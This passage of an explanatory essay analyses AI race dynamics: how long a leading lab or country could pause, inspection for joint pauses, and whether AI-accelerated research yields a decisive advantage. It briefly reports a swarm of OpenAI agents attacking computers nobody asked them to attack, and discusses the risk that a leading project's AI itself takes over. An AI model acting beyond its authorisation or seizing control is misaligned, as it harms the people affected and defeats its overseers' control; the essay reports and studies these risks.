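Most of this would take longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. Governments would have to start when they can foresee a dangerous capability, before any lab has built it. Toner thought they had already reached that point for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to having this ability. SaferAI later found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, so governments can't rely on safeguards in open-weight models to give them more time.

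Some of these measures would be quicker than others. Screening DNA orders mainly requires companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, while a universal flu vaccine needs scientific advances that may take many years. Masks and other protective equipment are useful against many pathogens, so governments can stockpile them without knowing which one an attacker might choose.

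## Can a leading lab or country spend its lead on safety?

A leader in AI can also use its lead to slow down. Under this plan, it develops at full speed until its models are almost dangerous, then spends most of its effort on making them safe, and still finishes ahead of less careful rivals. The lead can be temporary, but it must be at least several months long at the right moment, and the leader must be willing to give it up.

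### From a two-year lead to a deal with China

An influential 2024 version of the plan called for democracies to be about two years ahead of China, so that they could pause development for six months at the most dangerous stage to check that their systems were safe. With a lead of only two months, they would almost certainly race. It called an early treaty fanciful because either side could gain too much by breaking it, so the United States would offer China a deal only once it was clearly winning. The two-year lead was more a goal than a forecast, and most leads measured since then are well under a year.

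Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk.

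In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and slow the most advanced development. He also wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

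The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most about a year. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. International agreements could gain years, perhaps decades. The group's Plan A, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

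The year or two that Amodei wants is therefore about as long as the present American lead, or longer. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would be enough, but it depends on governments taking the necessary measures.

### How long could a leader stop?

Gan derives the link between a leader's calendar lead and how long it could stop before the follower caught up. As before, a is the follower's own research speed in points a month, G is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

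1. Before the leader stops, the follower advances at a + δG points a month. If the leader moves at the same speed, its calendar lead is G / (a + δG) months.
2. After the leader stops, all of the follower's progress goes into closing the gap, which shrinks by a + δG a month. If the gap was G₀ at the start, then after t months it is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. This reaches zero after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a) months, which is the catch-up time.
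3. Let u = δG₀/a, the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Dividing the catch-up time by the calendar lead gives

catch-up time / calendar lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

For a calendar lead of six months, the formula gives these catch-up times:

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | u | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
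| none | 0 | 6 months |
| 50% | 1 | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 3.9 | 12 months |
| 90% | 9 | 15.4 months |

The more the follower relied on copying, the more it slows down as the gap closes.

Gan calculated the 80% from the AI Futures Project's assumption of twelve months, so the formula can't confirm that assumption. That would require measuring diffusion separately, which nobody has done well. If only half of China's progress came from American work, a six-month lead would give about eight months instead of twelve.

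A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at v points a month, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. In the earlier example, the leader is 60 points ahead and the follower gains 2 points a month from its own research. If the leader slows from 10 points a month to 5, the gap shrinks towards 22.5 points but never closes. However, the time the leader could later stop before the follower catches up falls from twelve months towards seven, so slowing down early leaves less time to stop at the end, when the leader may need it. If the leader slows to 1 point a month, less than the follower gains from its own research, the follower overtakes it after about sixteen and a half months.

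Governments can gain more time by slowing the follower. In this example, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In Gan's fuller simulation, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. These figures don't account for the cost and difficulty of each measure, so they can't show whether better security or tighter chip controls would be the better investment.

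### What would the extra time buy?

Gan also simulates the chance of disaster, starting from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75% at full speed. The chance rises to 80% when both countries race. If the leader pauses for twelve months to do safety research and then restarts, the chance falls to 29%.

That large improvement depends on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other one, for example by defending the world against its rival's AI. If the follower also finishes, with its own, weaker safety work, the chance of disaster is 94% with the pause and 99% without it. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the pause brings the chance down to 47%. A leader that spends its lead on safety research but keeps the results secret may therefore gain very little, unless it can also stop a careless rival.

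The best time to slow down is also disputed. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Its preferred rule would cap the risk each company may create in a month. In Gan's simulation, such a cap lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the overall chance of disaster from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down just when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up until two countries are running very dangerous programmes at once.

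Another of the group's proposals does much better in the simulation. Labs would use 5% of their compute to improve capabilities, 25% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. This spreads the delay over the whole period, and the chance of disaster is 41%. None of these figures is a forecast, and Gan's simulation leaves out that the AI Futures Project would relax its cap if China sped up. Even so, anyone who wants to save the lead for the last stage needs a plan for a rival that doesn't slow down with them.

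### Will there be a lead left to spend?

People who expect a durable lead usually point to the cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty of switching to another company's AI. Abiri answers with figures from Stanford's AI Index. The best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. During this time the United States had about ten times as much AI compute, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

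Abiri attributes short leads mainly to falling costs, open publication and researchers changing jobs. In 2023, for example, developers openly released about two-thirds of new foundation models (large models that others can adapt). But cheaper training also helps the leader, and the American lead, though short, hasn't vanished.

Abiri is also arguing against a different plan, in which a country drops its safety rules to win and writes new ones afterwards. A leader who wants to slow down for nine months doesn't need a lead that lasts for decades, but the criticism still applies to anyone who wants to race now and be careful later.

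The AI Futures Project replies that racing may destroy the lead. American labs can't yet protect their models from a foreign government, so China might steal a very powerful model soon after an American lab trained it. Labs that slowed down while quickly improving their security might have a larger lead when it mattered most. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy.

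China might slow down too. According to Abiri, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they carried out a mandatory security assessment. This shows that the Chinese government will delay its own companies for some reasons, but one chatbot in 2023 is weak evidence of what it would do with AI that could decide a war.

### Would the leader dare to slow down?

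A leader that sees a rival getting close has a strong reason to speed up again. The AI Futures Project counts this option as an advantage of its plan, since the United States could return to full speed if China were about to take the lead. That would protect the United States from losing the race, but everyone would still face the risks of racing at the most dangerous stage, with China right behind.

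The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that each choose how much to invest in safety. Every bit of safety costs the same amount of performance. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance, then the first state's chance of winning is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

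where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a performance advantage of 0.5, a state has a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and over 99% if m is 10. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

If competing states learn each other's true abilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are nearly level and cut safety to win. The first effect is usually larger, so openness reduces the danger unless a small advantage is very decisive. Many people who want to spend a lead on safety believe that a lead of months in AI could let its owner dominate all rivals. If they are right, publishing an accurate measurement of a small American lead could make the race more dangerous.

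A bigger lead can also be more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier model, co-written by Trager, in which a wide gap lowers the risk between states that are not very hostile but raises it between bitter enemies. A country that dreads losing may take any gamble that gives it a chance. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

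### A pause by both sides

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, so the pause can last much longer than the time the follower would need to catch up. But either side might secretly continue. In Gan's model, the leader has twelve months to notice and respond if this happens at the start of the pause, but under six months after two years, because compute keeps growing during the pause.

Gan calculates how much inspection would deter cheating. In the main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both countries race. With p as the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

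3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

so inspectors need to catch a cheat only about 32% of the time. As the time to respond gets shorter, they have to look harder to keep that chance at 32%, and this costs more. In the example, inspection costs more than the pause is worth once the time to respond is below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both sides would keep the pause |
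|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | the pause never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | the pause never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs and the costs of inspection, so the dates are only illustrations, and the direction of the effects is more useful. Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause worth more to both countries, while faster growth in compute shortens the pause. Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of the table's dates would allow. The AI Futures Project recognizes that unused chips would pile up and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with them. In Gan's model, an agreement that stopped the growth of compute would keep the time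 to respond from shrinking.

The threat to restart also has to be credible. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the simulation, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive, and both sides would then keep the pause only until month 10.4. A country that slows down alone and plans to speed up if its rival gets close has the same problem, because the more dangerous it thinks the race is, the less its rival will believe that it would speed up.

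Gan treats passing the leader's frozen level as a victory in itself, which may make cheating look more attractive than it is. In the simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule is still the first to reach AI that is better than top human experts, even if the follower cheated from the beginning. If only finishing first counts, the follower gains much less by cheating.

### Has a leader ever done this?

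The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues write that he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The physicists found that this was very unlikely, but some still worried until the first test. The United States did not want to wait, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the Americans had a large lead that they could not safely count on. But uncertainty about Germany doesn't fully explain the hurry, because Germany surrendered two months before the first test and the project went on at full speed for use against Japan.

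The United States knew it was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles and could have tried to ban further tests, but Nixon and Kissinger preferred to keep the advantage.

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This is probably the closest a leading country has come to spending its lead on safety, but the United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and its officials saw little military use for biological ones. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme.

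Joint pauses have a slightly better record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, partly because of public fear of fallout. The pause lasted almost three years, until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests it had prepared in secret. The United States resumed testing two weeks later. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and most did so until they had agreed on safety rules. These scientists were competing for discoveries rather than military power, and their rivals stopped too.

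None of these is a clear case of a leader unilaterally giving up a valuable lead for safety. The list is short, though, and might leave out a government that slowed a secret programme.

### What did labs give up in 2026?

Anthropic has given up a little time. It has delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. That wait could get longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

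Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there may be six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to twelve weeks. The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would have made their work 20% faster, two weeks without it would set them back a little over two days. The AI Futures Project's version of the same rule would make labs wait about nine months.

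Anthropic fairly describes the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. The delay in pre-training is probably the larger sacrifice, since it can hold up everything that follows. Anthropic gives up much less if it uses its chips until January for other capabilities research than if it uses them for safety or for customers.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, and a company's lead over its competitors is different from a country's. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI gains first, and the United States stays about as far ahead of China as before. AI as a whole slows down only if the other leading labs do too. Those labs have at least been friendly to the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded well to Amodei's first essay, and *On Dario’s Second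 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's own wish for a slower pace.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing that race down. A slowdown that applies to everyone could suit the company in front. That is a good reason to have someone outside the industry set the pace and check that labs keep to it, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

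In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei also thinks companies need government support, because competition law makes it hard for them to agree on a slower pace. In the meantime, Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

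## Could self-improving AI turn a short lead into a permanent one?

An AI model can help its owner build a better model, whereas the atomic bomb did not help American physicists invent the next weapon any faster. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a six-month lead could be worth far more than it ever was in the past, and the record of short-lived edges would be a poor guide to the future.

### Why the same six months could matter more

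The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a six-month lead is a gap of 7 points. If AI made progress ten times faster, the same lead would be a gap of 70 points, as much as the best score now rises in five years.

The gap could also keep growing even if the follower stays six months behind. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every six months and the follower goes through the same stages as the leader. A gap of 7 points would grow to 14 after six months, 28 after a year and 56 after a year and a half.

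This assumes that followers don't get faster at copying. Suppose the leader gains v = 14 points a year, the follower gains a = 2.8 through its own research, and diffusion closes the gap at a rate of δ = 1.6 a year (about 13% a month). As in Gan's model, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, or 7 points. How the gap changes then depends on which of these rates increase.

| What becomes ten times faster | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
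|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 points | 6 months |
| The leader's research only | 86 points | 7.4 months |
| Both sides' research | 70 points | 6 months |
| Both sides' research and diffusion | 7 points | 18 days |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows twelvefold but the calendar lead grows by just six weeks, so measuring the lead in months alone would miss most of the change. But if diffusion speeds up as much as research, the leader gains nothing.

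Progress in AI has sped up once already. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Chinese models caught up with GPT-4 the next month, after 14 months, and every later lag was shorter than that. So the lead in months shrank when progress accelerated, as it would if diffusion had kept up. However, the acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which other labs soon copied, and a lab whose own AI does its research would be harder to imitate.

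### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its owner could dominate the world. Whether anyone gets one depends largely on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes. If it takes weeks and the second project is months behind, the first will finish the transition before the second starts it. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

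Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive lead. He assumes for the sake of argument that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910, and that several countries in the last 300 years could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. With progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead would be between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would be able to take over at 30% or more.

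Kokotajlo answers the common objection that one project can't out-research the rest of the world by arguing that it doesn't have to, because it can use everyone else's published work and keep its own secret. Suppose the leading lab makes 12 discoveries a month and the second lab makes 10, and both keep them secret. Everybody else makes 100 a month and publishes them. After a year the leader can use 1,344 discoveries and the second lab 1,320. The leader made only about a tenth of all the discoveries, but it is ahead of everyone and its lead grows every month, and faster still if each discovery speeds up research.

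### Were rivals ever thirty years behind?

Kokotajlo concedes that no industrial power ever got thirty years ahead of all the others. Britain used laws to try to keep its early industrial machinery to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and skills. Kokotajlo expects an AI lab to leak less than a whole economy does.

He also points out that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. But France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain launched *Warrior* about a year later. An ironclad could have destroyed a wooden fleet, but France, Britain's main rival, no longer had to rely on wooden ships. Germany matched the *Dreadnought* in less than three years, and the Soviet Union matched the atomic bomb in four.

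The United States had stealth aircraft more than thirty years before China, but this did not let it dominate China. It was ahead in one technology, and China still had nuclear weapons. Countries that were behind in almost everything could sometimes buy what they couldn't make. Ethiopia, for example, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with a larger force and many imported rifles.

So the comparison makes it plausible that a thirty-year lead in everything would be overwhelming, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to get one. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he mistakenly equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be 5 to 50 years. Six months would be worth thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

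### Could research speed up that much?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so thinking faster doesn't make them faster at everything. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI makes researchers nine times faster and they get no more chips, software improves only three times as fast. Overall progress speeds up even less, perhaps twofold, because part of it comes from bigger training runs. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that a lab needs to make its researchers about ten times faster to keep overall progress at twice its old pace.

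By the same formula, for software progress to be ten times as fast, researchers would have to work a hundred times as fast or have many more chips. This doesn't rule out the tenfold speed-up in the first example, but AI would have to help researchers far more than it does now.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives a more optimistic calculation from the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. About half the progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would be about five times as fast even without more computing power. Better researchers may also waste fewer experiments. The two calculations are compatible because Cotra asks how much faster researchers must be to improve the algorithms, while the scenario assumes the algorithms already improve ten times as fast.

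It takes time to turn even a much better model into power. Astral Codex Ten mentions the time needed to build factories and the regulations that slow automation. An army would also have to build new weapons and train people to use them. Hacking is an important exception, because a lab can run a new model on its existing chips and attack computers anywhere within hours.

### Rivals who don't wait

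In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress through projects of their own. The superintelligence would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening to retaliate.

A rival that expected the leader to pass this test would have good reason to act first. It could steal the model, sabotage the project, or attack data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack might look less risky to such a rival than permanent defeat. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. But the usual case for racing assumes that rivals understand the stakes, a project that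 needs enormous data centres is hard to hide, and if rivals can still expect to win, the leader isn't far ahead.

States have often considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes but have only sometimes done so. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but the United States did not attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic monopoly by spying and building its own bomb. Attacking another nuclear power's data centres would be much more dangerous than bombing the Iraqi reactor was, so a rival might well start with theft and sabotage.

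Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that nobody can be confident a better AI model would win a war, because systems that do very well in controlled tests often fail against an enemy who adapts. Tanks, strategic bombing and small drones all performed in ways few people had expected. The leader also can't be sure what its rival has stolen. Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone noticed.

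Drexler accepts that AI could eventually let one side dominate. But if it becomes clear who will win, the losing side may take extreme steps, such as a nuclear explosion high above the coast that destroys electronics for hundreds of kilometres inland. He recommends agreements that let each side verify the other's capabilities and limits without learning its secrets.

The leader might not control its own advantage. Kokotajlo worried mainly that the leading project's AI would take over, rather than the people who built it. Katzke and Futerman add that the risk of losing control is highest during the very rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage.

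### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

The AI evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

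*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than other work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence from the public version because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that leading companies would "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries. They have done so only partly, since they still sell models that rivals can distil.

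The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's findings. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. But they don't assume that the leader could keep it to itself, because they think China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps the model itself.

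Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are reading too much into METR's report, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the faster progress, but not computing power for experiments. If Anthropic had doubled the usual growth of its experiments, that alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. A lab whose researchers are getting faster would naturally give them more chips. Rivals with enough chips could do the same, though Chinese labs would find it harder.

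Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic employees reported that AI makes them up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies the latest AI makes researchers about 1.3 times faster than they would be with GPT-5.2. The full effect of AI must be larger, since GPT-5.2 also helps them, but a twelvefold speedup looks very high by comparison.

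### Has the gap between labs grown?

If Anthropic gained 27 points a year while a rival that started level gained only 14, the rival would be 13 points behind after a year. Public models show no sign of this. Google DeepMind was far behind in the spring of 2026, but Tadepalli writes that its newest Gemini models were roughly level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's by November. The best open-weight model, launched that month, also trailed by less than the best one had in July.

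The gap between unreleased models may still have grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when METR counts models Anthropic has not released. Tadepalli agrees that Google is probably still behind on unreleased models, but asks how it caught up on released ones if better internal models were decisive. Google may have caught up because its research is speeding up too. In that case, AI-driven research makes several labs faster without putting one permanently ahead.

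These observations would help to tell a compounding lead from the older pattern:

| Observation | Compounding lead | Older pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lead as progress speeds up | stays the same or grows | shrinks about as fast as progress speeds up |
| Speed-up from AI | much larger at the leading lab | similar at several labs |
| Capability gap between unreleased models | grows with each generation | stays roughly level or closes between jumps |
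| Leader's pace without extra chips for experiments | keeps rising | levels off |
| Followers when the leader stops selling its best models | fall further behind | keep up through their own research and leaks |

To check most of these, METR or a government would have to run the same tests on unreleased models at several labs every few months. Release dates alone could be misleading, because a lab with a compounding lead would have a strong reason to keep its best models to itself.
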